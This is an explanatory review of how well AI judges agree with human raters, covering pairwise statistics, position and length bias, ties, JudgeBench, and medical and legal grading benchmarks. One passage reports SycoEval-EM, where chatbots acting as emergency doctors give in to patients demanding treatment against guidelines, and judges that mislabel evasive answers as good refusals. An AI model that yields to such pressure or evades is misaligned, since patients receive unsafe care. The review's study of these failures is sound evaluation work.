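*M-GATE*, a 2026 benchmark from the language company RWS, has its judges read only English. The model under test translates an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three small judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compare the two English versions and score from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. For validation, three professional linguists scored 300 of these round-trip translations without seeing the judges' scores. The sample covered 12 languages in three equal groups, from those with plenty of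 online text, such as German and Japanese, to those with very little, such as Tigrinya and Dzongkha.

The judges' average scores correlated with the linguists' average scores at 0.78. The paper calls this at least as high as agreement among the linguists, but its figure for that agreement, 0.71, is the correlation between pairs of individual linguists, not between averages. One judge and one linguist correlated at about 0.65, slightly less than two linguists did. By the standard formula for averages, a second panel of three similar linguists would correlate with the first at about 0.88, so the judges are useful but don't yet replace a panel.

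Agreement hardly varied with a language's resources, at 0.80 for the best-supported languages, 0.77 for the middle group and 0.78 for the least supported. The judges scored 0.29 and 0.35 points below the linguists in the first two groups, but level with them in the third. *M-GATE* treats the lower scores as harmless because they apply to every model, which is fair when ranking models. When comparing languages, though, the judges' scores understate the disadvantage of poorly supported ones by about 0.3 points. Even so, the measured gap is more than a point.

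The correlation is stable because the judges read only English, so it does not show that they could assess a text in Dzongkha. The paper cites research showing that judges become unreliable in such languages. *M-GATE* also acknowledges that the judges score meaning and ignore style, and that round-trip translation can mislead, since a poor translation may come back as good English, or a good one garbled.

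### Figures side by side

In the table, "individual" means that the judge was compared with one person at a time, and "majority" or "averages" means that it was compared with several people's combined verdict. The last two columns are directly comparable only where both use the same kind of comparison.

| Source | Judge | Raters | Measure | Judge–human | Human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, MT-Bench, first turn | GPT-4 | 58, mostly graduate students | Raw agreement, individual, ties dropped | 85% | 81% |
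| Same | GPT-4 | Same | Raw agreement, individual, ties counted | 66% | 63% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 | Website users | Raw agreement, individual, ties dropped | 87% | not measured |
| Same | GPT-4 | Same | Raw agreement, individual, ties counted | 64% | not measured |
| Dubois and colleagues | 13 simulated annotators | 16 screened crowd workers | Raw agreement, majority of three, no ties allowed | 65% | 66%, same target |
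| Lee and colleagues, summaries | PaLM 2 Large | Human annotators, confident labels only | Raw agreement, individual | 78.0% | 73–77%, from an earlier study |
| Lee and colleagues, helpful dialogue | PaLM 2 Large | Human annotators | Raw agreement, individual | 69.1% | not given |
| Bavaresco and colleagues, categories | GPT-4o | Experts and non-experts | Average kappa | 0.28 | varies by dataset |
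| Bavaresco and colleagues, graded scores | GPT-4o | Experts and non-experts | Average Spearman correlation | 0.50 | varies by dataset |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human annotators | Raw agreement, individual, ties counted | 63.7% | 44.0% |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.8 | Same | Same | 65.0% | 44.0% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | A language model | 288 crowd workers | Raw agreement, majority, no ties allowed | 72.0% | 56.0%, individual |
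| *M-GATE* | Three small judges | Three linguists | Pearson correlation of averages | 0.78 | 0.71, individual |
| Same | One judge at a time | Same | Pearson correlation, individual | about 0.65 | 0.71 |

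## When two answers are close in quality

A judge that is equally good in two studies can agree with people 82% of the time in one and 66% in the other if the second contains more pairs of nearly equal answers. A statistical model of pairwise choices shows how large this effect can be.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, and researchers now use it to rank chatbots. Each answer has a strength, which is a number on an open-ended scale. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

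chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

This is the logistic function. It gives 50% when the gap is zero and approaches 100% as the gap grows. Nobody can observe the strengths directly, so researchers collect many verdicts and calculate which strengths would make those verdicts most likely.

With a gap of 0.4, a rater picks the better answer 60% of the time. Two raters agree when both pick the better answer (36%) or both pick the worse one (16%), so they agree 52% of the time. A judge that always picks the better answer agrees with a rater 60% of the time. With a gap of 2.0, a rater picks the better answer 88% of the time, two raters agree 79% of the time, and the same judge agrees with a rater 88% of the time.

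| | Gap of 0.4 | Gap of 2.0 | Test with 80% wide gaps | Test with 80% close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 52% | 79% | 74% | 57% |
| Rater and a judge that always picks the better answer | 60% | 88% | 82% | 66% |
| Rater and a judge that tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each close pair also provides little evidence about how good a judge is. A perfect judge beats a coin toss by only 10 percentage points on close pairs, compared with 38 on wide ones. By the usual statistical standards, telling the two apart takes about 200 close pairs but only about a dozen wide ones.

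The model treats every split between raters as chance variation around a single scale. But if the 40% who prefer the weaker answer are always the same people, because different groups value different things, then "the better answer" only means the more popular one.

### Errors that barely change a ranking

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that errors on close pairs do little harm when the judge is used to produce a ranking. With a gap in strength of 0.4, the expected verdict is only 1.5 times as likely as the opposite one, so a surprising verdict hardly changes the estimated strengths, and these surprises average out over many comparisons. With a gap of 2.0, the expected verdict is 7.4 times as likely, so a wrong one distorts the estimates much more.

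In one test, simulated judges all matched a simulated human's choices on exactly 60% of pairs. Some judges spread their disagreements evenly, while others concentrated them on pairs with wide gaps in quality. The more a judge's disagreements fell on those pairs, the worse its ranking was, even though its agreement rate was the same.

The simulation probably exaggerates the effect. A judge whose disagreements all fall on wide gaps has to match the human on every close pair, including nearly random choices that no real judge can predict. Errors on wide gaps also lower agreement with a single rater more than the argument suggests. In the Bradley–Terry example, a judge that always picks the worse answer loses 20 points of agreement on the close pairs and 76 on the wide ones. The objection is stronger when the reference label is the majority vote of many raters, because then an error lowers agreement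 by the same amount on every pair. Brocai and Becker themselves report that the differences between judges shrink when judges choose at random on close pairs, and when overall agreement is higher than 60%.

Their other evidence comes from two collections of texts that people had already rated. For CLEAR, teachers compared excerpts from school texts and chose the one that students would understand more easily. ASAP 2.0 contains students' argumentative essays, scored from 1 to 6. Brocai and Becker took 200 texts from each and had six small models judge pairs of them in both orders. They measured how often a model chose the same text both times, which they call consistency, and how closely its final ranking followed the human one.

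Google's smallest Gemma model chose the same text both times on only 22% of the CLEAR pairs, and on 9% of the quarter of pairs closest in quality. Yet its ranking of the texts correlated with the teachers' at 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 of GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Gemma's contradictory verdicts amounted to ties, and its consistent verdicts were enough to put the texts roughly in order.

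Across all the judges and both collections, consistency on the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. For the narrowest quarter, the correlation was 0.25. For all pairs together it was 0.56, which was not statistically significant.

These correlations are based on only 12 data points, from the same six judges on two collections. With so few, overall consistency could still be moderately useful for choosing a judge. All the texts come from education. Brocai and Becker chose small models because larger ones were already near the top of the scale on these texts. Consistency also measures only whether a judge agrees with itself, not whether it is right.

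### Using disagreement among raters to find close pairs

Outside collections like these, researchers seldom know how much two answers differ in quality. How much the raters disagree is an obvious substitute, although Brocai and Becker know of no systematic study of how well it reflects the difference in quality.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) provides some evidence that items human raters disagree on are also harder for AI judges. Its dataset, UPHELD, uses conversations written by professional scriptwriters. Language models wrote alternatives to individual replies, and five people compared each alternative with the original on content, style and whether it was a reasonable next reply. The raters' average kappa was only 0.33. The table shows how well AI judges agreed with the most common human score, grouped by how many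 raters gave that score.

| Raters who gave the most common score | Judge using a 1-to-5 scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All 5 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Some of the rise is unsurprising, because a unanimous score is a more reliable reference label. The unanimous group probably also contains many easy items, since the raters agreed most about the random replies and the rewordings of the original that the researchers had included as a check. Even so, the 1-to-5 judge was well short of full agreement on items that all five people scored the same, and human disagreement can't explain those errors.

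Tuning a judge for difficult items can make it less accurate on easier ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports how accurately judges classified items that its benchmark calls "nearly agree" and "ambiguous". With a basic prompt, judges were right on 98.1% of the "nearly agree" items and 61.8% of the ambiguous ones, making 47 and 359 errors respectively. A longer prompt with examples reduced errors on ambiguous items to 316 but raised errors on "nearly agree" items to 159, so total errors rose from 406 to 475.

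### Flips and ties

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts when the order of two answers was swapped. GPT-3.5 had written both answers to each question, so the pairs were close by design. GPT-4 was consistent in 65.0% of cases, favoured whichever answer came first in 30.0%, and favoured whichever came second in 5.0%. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its consistency to 77.5%, but Zheng and colleagues warned that this didn't necessarily make it more accurate. They also noted that even people could not always tell the answers apart. A tie is often the best verdict on such pairs, so the test mainly shows whether a judge can recognise when two answers are about equally good.

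Position bias is smaller in some recent judges but hasn't disappeared. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50% on MT-Bench's ordinary pairs. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, examined what judges do when they can't tell which of two items is better. Four small open models chose which of two passages, already graded by human assessors, better answered a search query. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and Yu and colleagues counted contradictory choices as a tie. The models tied on 24 to 45% of pairs and chose the worse passage in both orders on only 4 to 10%. Excluding ties, they were right on 85 to 93% of pairs. Ties were more common on harder pairs.

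If a model chose at random on pairs it couldn't decide, then across both orders it would contradict itself on half of those pairs and choose the worse passage twice on a quarter. Counting contradictions as ties, wrong winners would be at least half as common as ties. For Qwen they were less than a tenth as common, so position probably decided most of its undecided pairs. This position bias is fairly easy to find, because judging in both orders exposes it.

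But nearly a third of the easiest pairs, which set one of the best passages against an irrelevant one, also ended in ties. These ties are failures because the passages aren't close in quality. The models' stated probabilities would not have revealed them. In about 75% of ties, a model gave more than 95% probability to its choice in both orders, even though the choices contradicted each other.

A judge that scores one answer at a time produces a tie when it gives two answers the same score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 66.5% of comparisons between similar candidates ended in a tie. These ties matter when a system generates several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. In Landesberg's example,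 four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties all four, the system picks at random and gets 0.74 on average, compared with 0.90 if it had picked the best answer.

When GPT-5 chose among four answers in this way, it captured only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.27 within a prompt and 0.47 over the whole dataset. The higher figure might look acceptable in a validation study, but much of that correlation arose because both sets of scores tended to be higher on the same prompts, which doesn't help anyone choose between answers to a single prompt.

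In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 did much better when it saw both answers together than when it judged them separately. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. For the pairs it had tied but whose reference scores differed, direct comparison almost always produced a winner and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for small gaps in reference score to 94.1% for large ones, much as the Bradley–Terry model would predict. Landesberg took the reference scores from an existing dataset without checking them, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised the overall results.

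### Pairs that are hard but not close

Two answers can be hard to tell apart even when one is clearly better. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected 350 such pairs for *JudgeBench* from exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems, all with answers that a program can check. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair contains one right and one wrong answer, both written by GPT-4o, so a judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

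A split vote doesn't prove that two answers are close in quality. Hurried crowd workers might split on a pair even when nearly all raters who could solve the problem would choose the right answer.

JudgeBench shows a judge each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. The judge gets a point if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. A judge that guessed at random between the two answers would score 25%, so early judges that scored 35% or 40% weren't necessarily doing worse than chance. GPT-4o scored 56.6%. The best judge in the original study, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, scored 80.9%.

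Scores also depend on which model wrote the pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs made from GPT-4o's answers but 44.8% on pairs made from its own. GPT-4o did slightly worse on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own, which suggests that Claude's pairs were harder in general.

Newer judges do much better. In tests that Norman and colleagues ran in March and April 2026, the scores were as follows.

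| Judge | JudgeBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because Norman and colleagues used a single verdict per pair and left out ties. The change in scoring probably explains most of GPT-4o's ten-point gain. The leading judges improved by more than scoring alone can explain, though some of the source questions may have been in their training data. Norman and colleagues also list creative writing as a benchmark category, which doesn't match the original, so their description of the data may be unreliable.

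The same judges were much harder to separate on MT-Bench, where their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, than on JudgeBench, where they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. MT-Bench's reference labels are human votes, and disagreement among the voters limits how well any judge can match them. JudgeBench's labels are verified, so a perfect judge would score 100%.

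Other pairs are misleading because the worse answer looks better. The adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark that Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that departs from it but has more surface appeal. For example, a user might ask two models for a one-sentence summary and get one plain sentence from the first and three polished paragraphs from the second. Nearly all readers who check the instruction will choose the sentence, so the gap in quality is wide.

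Only reference labels, from a program or from people who have checked the instruction, can expose a judge that is swayed by polish. Judging the pair in both orders won't, because such a judge will pick the polished answer each time. Tan and colleagues tested five judges on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and found a 33-point difference between the best and the worst.

### When close pairs matter

Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and when people use judges to rank leading models. If one model wins 52.5% of comparisons against another, it takes about 3,100 comparisons to detect the difference reliably, even with a judge that reproduces people's preferences exactly.

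In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four AI judges scored 23 models on legal tasks. The top five models' confidence intervals overlapped with one another but not with those of models in the middle of the table. The intervals reflect variation between exams, so they would not show whether all the judges favored one model's style.

Two equally good models don't always give answers that are close in quality. One may be better at code and the other at writing letters, so their answers differ widely on each question while their wins balance out. This may partly explain why GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time on evenly matched models in MT-Bench, well above the 60% maximum under the Bradley–Terry model when the gap is 0.4. The 70% figure also leaves out ties, and excluding them would have removed many of the closest pairs.

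In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested whether AI judges could detect small differences between search systems. They sorted search results into a perfect order according to human labels, then made five worse versions by swapping good results with bad ones. The human labels showed a statistically significant difference between every pair of versions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro put three of the 15 pairs in the wrong order on data from 2019 and one on data from 2020. It also missed a clear difference between two real search systems and found a significant difference between two others where the human labels showed none.

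Gemini 1.5 Pro made its largest error where the gap in quality was wide. It scored every system that used a language model to order results above the perfect version, which had a large lead according to the human labels. The human scores somewhat favour the perfect version, because the same labels were used to build it and to score it, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and newer judges may do better. Still, the result shows why a ranking that looks accurate within one family of systems may fail when a different kind of system is added.

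How much errors on close pairs matter depends mainly on whether they are random. If one model beats another 55% of the time and the judge picks at random on 60% of the pairs, the measured win rate falls to 52%. The better model still comes out ahead, but it takes about six times as many comparisons to show it.

Suppose the two models are equally good, and the judge picks the longer answer on those 60% of pairs. If the first model writes the longer answer 70% of the time, it will win 62% of all comparisons. A real gap of about 0.5 would produce the same result, and more comparisons would not correct the error. Brocai and Becker say that a judge that is right on wide gaps and uses length to settle close ones is much better than a judge that does the opposite. That holds for ranking 200 school texts of very different difficulty, but such a judge could still put two leading models in the wrong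 order.

The same distinction applies to training. Both answers in a training pair often come from the same model, as in the AlpacaFarm study, so many pairs are close. A random error on such a pair does little harm because either answer would have been acceptable, but consistently choosing the longer one does more harm because the reward model learns that preference. This is an inference from how training works, since Brocai and Becker tested only rankings and Landesberg tested only the choice between finished answers.

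A researcher can check whether a judge favors longer answers by counting how often it picks the longer one in pairs where human raters split. The baseline is how often the raters pick the longer answer, not 50%, because they may favor longer answers too. The same check works for an answer's position, its formatting and the model that wrote it. Detecting a ten-percentage-point lean takes about 200 split pairs, more than the total number of pairs in many validation studies.

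## Medicine

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, which covers 134 studies, describes agreement between AI judges and experts as moderate to strong where researchers measured it. But researchers may have been less likely to publish results when their judge did badly. Of the 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, 13 involved no human evaluators and another 21 had between one and four. Only 13 of the 49 tested their judge for any kind of bias, and only one checked whether it favoured longer answers.

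In 42 of the 49 medical studies, the judge scored one answer at a time against set criteria instead of comparing pairs of answers. A hospital needs to know whether a chatbot's advice is safe, and a pairwise comparison shows only whether it is better than another chatbot's. The drawback of scoring answers individually is that the score depends on how strict the judge is.

### Five clinical tasks

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, assembled a benchmark called GRAND-ROUNDS from seven earlier studies. It contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Three leading commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5) and five smaller open models then scored the same answers using the original rubrics.

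Two of the five tasks are diagnosis, one on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the other on emergency cases from a Boston hospital. Both are scored from 0 to 5, where 5 means that the list of possible diagnoses includes the right one. A third task has a 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning, which gives points for evidence for and against each possible diagnosis as well as for the final one. The other two are consultation notes, which have a 10-point rubric, and questions about how to manage a patient, which each have their own rubric.

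Buckley and colleagues counted two scores as agreeing if they differed by at most one point on the 0-to-5 scale, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on the other tasks. The table shows the commercial judge that came closest to the physicians on each task, with weighted kappa in brackets.

| Task | Closest commercial judge | Judge and physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation notes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% (0.81) | 77% (0.83) |
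| Emergency cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% (0.77) | 88% (0.66) |
| Diagnostic reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Published cases | GPT-5 | 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.68) |
| Patient management | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% (0.88) | 95% (0.90) |

Claude matched the physicians on notes and emergency cases, and Gemini matched them on diagnostic reasoning and, by one point, on notes. GPT-5 did not match them on any task, and none of the eight judges matched them on published cases or patient management. Without these results, a researcher would have had no good way to choose a judge.

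The comparison also slightly favours the judges. Where several physicians had scored an answer, the judge was compared with their reconciled or average score, but the physicians were compared with one another individually. This could account for much of Claude's five-point lead on notes.

Agreement and kappa sometimes give different results for the same judge. On diagnostic reasoning, Gemini's scores fell within 10% of the physicians' as often as the physicians' scores fell within 10% of each other's, but its kappa was much lower (0.80 against 0.92), probably because its misses were larger. On patient management, the judge's kappa was almost the same as the physicians', but its agreement was 11 points lower. Kappa there was calculated on individual questions, and agreement on each case's total score. Random differences between physicians on individual questions partly cancel out in the total,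 but a judge's consistent tendency to score high or low does not.

### Strict on one task, lenient on the next

The judges differed most on diagnostic reasoning, where Gemini agreed with the physicians on 68% of answers, GPT-5 on 30% and Claude on 28%. GPT-5 and Claude probably agreed less largely because they graded more strictly. On average, the physicians and Gemini both gave 74% of the available points, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. A judge that marked every answer 15 percentage points too low would never come within the 10% margin for agreement. A lack of general ability doesn't seem to explain the gap, because Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, agreed with the physicians on 55% of answers.

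A single correction for each judge wouldn't bring its scores into line with the physicians'. Claude was the strictest of the three commercial judges on the published cases, giving an average of 71% where the physicians gave 88%. On the emergency cases it was the most lenient, giving 82% where the physicians gave 78%. Raising its scores to correct for the published cases would move them further from the physicians' on the emergency cases.

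Averaging the three commercial judges' scores didn't help either. In Buckley and colleagues' study, the average agreed with the physicians on only 44% of the diagnostic reasoning answers, because two strict judges outweighed the one whose marks were at the right level.

### Training a judge on a panel's scores

Buckley and colleagues then trained their own judge, PrecepTron, by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on a small part of the physicians' scores. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The training data covered 2 to 46 cases per task. For diagnostic reasoning, there were 93 scored answers to two cases.

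Agreement with the physicians rose on all five tasks, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. It went from 82% to 92% on published cases, matching the physicians' agreement with each other, and from 46% to 61% on diagnostic reasoning, still below both the physicians and Gemini. Changing only the prompt was less reliable. Adding five scored examples lowered agreement on notes from 76% to 67%, and an automatic prompt optimiser lowered it on patient management from 72% to 63%. Buckley and colleagues tried these methods only on Qwen3-32B, and the commercial models might respond better.

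Physicians gave most answers high scores, and a model trained on such data can learn to score everything highly. To prevent this, Buckley and colleagues repeated the rarer low and middle scores in the training data, up to five times each. On notes, leaving out this repetition lowered agreement only from 79% to 77%, but it lowered weighted kappa from 0.72 to 0.51. Even with the repetition, training on the emergency cases raised agreement from 87% to 91% but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60.

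The test cases were new to the judge, but two of the tasks had very few. All 185 test answers on diagnostic reasoning respond to the same four cases, and the patient management test has three cases. Many answers to one case give little evidence of how the judge would score answers about another disease.

PrecepTron's scores reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new grading by physicians. This makes it a plausible substitute for the original graders, but Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that it also inherits those graders' preferences and biases.

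In one experiment, the AI judge PrecepTron scored GPT-5's answers after GPT-5 had read only the first few words of a case. One case began with a 70-year-old woman who had a racing heart and fatigue, and GPT-5 suggested an overactive thyroid or one of two heart rhythm disorders. She actually had an abnormal passage between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, which developed after a procedure to treat one of those rhythm disorders. PrecepTron gave GPT-5's list 5 out of 5, the score for a list that contains the right diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment and suggest that it may reflect a lenient physician in the training data.

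The rubric can also be at fault. In another case, a 65-year-old man had lacked stamina since his wife's death and had lost weight. GPT-5 suggested depression, a hidden cancer (particularly of the colon) or heart failure. The man had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The answer still received at least 80% of the points, because the 19-point rubric gives points for well-organised reasoning even when the diagnosis is wrong. Comparing the judge with physicians wouldn't reveal this problem, since the physicians used the same rubric.

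### Grading one criterion at a time

HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, has the judge make many yes-or-no decisions instead of giving one overall score. Each item is a health conversation with a rubric that physicians wrote for it. A criterion carries positive points if it describes something the answer should do and negative points if it describes an error or a danger. The judge reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. The final score is the sum of the points for all criteria met, divided by the total possible positive points.

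Suppose a rubric for chest pain gives 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for advising them not to drive and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and takes off 8 for suggesting that they wait until morning. An answer that meets the first two criteria gets 15 / 20, or 0.75. If it also suggests waiting, it gets 7 / 20, or 0.35. A judge that overlooked the suggestion to wait would more than double the answer's score.

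OpenAI checked its judge using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Random guessing gives about 0.5. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* reports that the judge scored between 0.57 and 0.71 against physicians, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other. The judge did about as well as another physician, but at the bottom of these ranges neither did much better than guessing.

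*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found higher agreement among physicians on a Chinese benchmark with 30 yes-or-no criteria for each case. Two separate groups of physicians each made 82,500 decisions about the same answers from 11 models, and the average macro F1 between the groups was 0.772. GPT-5.1, the main judge, scored 0.779 against the first group and 0.738 against the second. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.782 and 0.771, which rose to 0.844 and 0.808 after training on physicians' decisions. The trained judge was tested on answers from models outside its training data, but apparently on the same 250 cases, so it may have learned how physicians read those particular criteria.

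All three judges agreed more closely with the first group, in which 80 of the 90 physicians were residents, than with the second, whose members were more senior. JUDGE-BENCH showed a similar gap between non-experts and experts. The groups may differ in ways other than seniority, but a validation study that recruits only junior doctors could overstate how well a judge agrees with senior ones.

GPT-5.1 was also strict. It counted 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of physicians. *ClinConsensus* gives an answer credit only if it meets at least 10 of the 30 criteria. Zheng, Li and colleagues chose that threshold because physicians' answers met about 10 criteria on average when other physicians graded them. GPT-5.1 grades the chatbots' answers, and on average it credits each one with four or five fewer criteria than physicians do, so an answer that physicians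 would credit with 13 could fall below the threshold. Zheng, Li and colleagues describe the resulting scores as conservative, which is fair unless someone uses them to compare chatbots with doctors.

### Two physicians and a settled label

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. To validate an AI judge, two physicians independently decided whether one model's answers met each criterion, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.51 and a balanced F1 of 0.756. Nine judge set-ups had balanced F1 scores against the settled labels ranging from 0.795, for GPT-6.1 Sol, to 0.851, for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model run without extended reasoning.

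All nine judges scored above the physicians' 0.756, but that figure measures the physicians' agreement with each other, while the judges were scored against the label the group settled on. Each criterion is either met or not met, so when the two physicians disagreed, the final label matched one of them. If the group kept every verdict the two physicians shared, the average physician matched the final labels on about 88% of the criteria, more often than any judge.

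That figure overstates the physicians' accuracy, since their own verdicts helped determine the labels. If two physicians agree 75.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each is right about 86% of the time. On that estimate, the best judge is about as accurate as one physician, and the others are somewhat less accurate.

### When the criterion is wrong

Hisada and colleagues also show that a judge can apply a rubric faithfully and still give a misleading score. One HealthBench conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its rubric required the answer to mention Brazilian emergency numbers. The researchers machine-translated the conversation and rubric into Japanese and collected 54 answers from 18 models. None met the criterion. When the researchers changed the criterion to Japan's ambulance number (119), 48 of the same answers met it. A physician who applied the original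 criterion literally would also have failed all 54 answers, in perfect agreement with the judge.

Some HealthBench criteria were wrong regardless of country. Hisada and colleagues found one original rubric that deducted 8 points for correct first-aid advice, and another that both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original benchmark rather than from translation or differences between countries.

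These errors affected individual verdicts more than model rankings. When a criterion was reworded or adapted but the conversation stayed the same, the judge's verdict on the same answer changed 17.7% of the time. The judge also changed 7.3% of its verdicts when the criterion had stayed the same, so part of the 17.7% is inconsistency. The two rubrics ranked the 18 models similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82.

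### Easy and hard criteria

Agreement can be nearly perfect when the criterion is a plain question about what happened. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots in the role of an emergency doctor would give in to pressure. Over ten exchanges, a simulated patient kept asking for treatment or tests that guidelines advise against, such as opioids for ordinary back pain or a CT scan for a migraine. Three judges (GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) classified the chatbot's behavior in each conversation as giving in, refusing appropriately, refusing inappropriately or avoiding the question, and the majority decided.

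Two physicians independently classified 95 of the conversations. On whether the chatbot gave in, the judges' majority verdict had a kappa of 0.957 with one physician and 0.936 with the other, and the physicians had a kappa of 0.936 with each other. Each of these values corresponds to only two or three disagreements. The data also suited kappa, because the chatbot gave in during just under half of the conversations.

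The judges did much worse on avoidance. Their majority verdict was never avoidance, while one physician chose that label for 5 conversations and the other for 10. The judges counted 53 conversations as appropriate refusals, compared with 47 and 42 for the physicians, so they probably treated most of the evasive conversations as good refusals. Gemini labelled 7 conversations as avoidance, but GPT-4o mini and Grok never used the label and outvoted it. Peng and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect their main result, the rate of giving in. It does make some chatbots look better at refusing than they are.

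Raters can see in the transcript whether a doctor agreed to order the scan, but to identify evasion they have to decide how direct an answer should be. Even the two physicians differed on how often the chatbots fell short. *ClinConsensus* reports a similar difficulty. Its two groups of physicians agreed least about the answers from Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with macro F1 scores of 0.706 and 0.715. According to Zheng, Li and colleagues, the cases with low agreement often involved plausible answers that implied, without stating, when to seek emergency care or how to follow up. Severity is hard to rate for a related reason, as the physicians' disagreements with the judge in DischargeBench showed.

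Across the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, AI judges agreed with human raters more on structured documentation (0.82 to 0.93), such as checking whether a summary is complete, than on complex reasoning (0.47 to 0.71). These ranges mix different statistics, so they show only the general direction. Clinicians also disagree with each other on complex reasoning. In MedHELM, a set of medical tests, the intraclass correlation (a measure of how closely raters' scores match) was 0.47 between a panel of AI judges and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves.

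Williams and colleagues compared five AI judges with clinicians on 11 criteria, according to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining the judges into a jury helped little.

Bokov and colleagues tuned their AI judge's prompt separately for each of nine criteria, using physicians' ratings of 80 cases and holding out another 30 for testing. Their rubric, which scores each criterion from 0 to 3, also makes factual accuracy easier to judge. An answer that invents a clinically significant fact, such as a test result, gets 0 for factual accuracy, however well the rest reads. A diagnosis or treatment plan that relies on the invented fact gets at most 1. The judge still has to decide which facts are significant, but it can check a test result against the case description.

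## Law and other professional work

A grader can easily check some parts of a legal answer, such as whether a cited article exists or whether a deadline had passed. The rest is harder to check because the reasoning often matters more than the result. For example, the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, asks candidates to write a judgment on a set case. The marks depend far less on which side wins than on whether the candidate chose the right provisions and applied them correctly.

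Two good answers can also argue differently. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) tell the AI judges in *GPBAM*, their benchmark of German law exams, to credit departures from the model solution if they are legally sound. The judge must then decide whether an argument is sound, which lawyers themselves argue about.

Lawyers disagree about marks too. Zubaer and colleagues cite research in which many markers regraded the same exam answers on the German scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average. Two typical markers would be closer, because the gap between the extremes grows with the number of markers. If there were ten markers and their marks followed a bell curve, two picked at random would differ by about 2.4 points on average.

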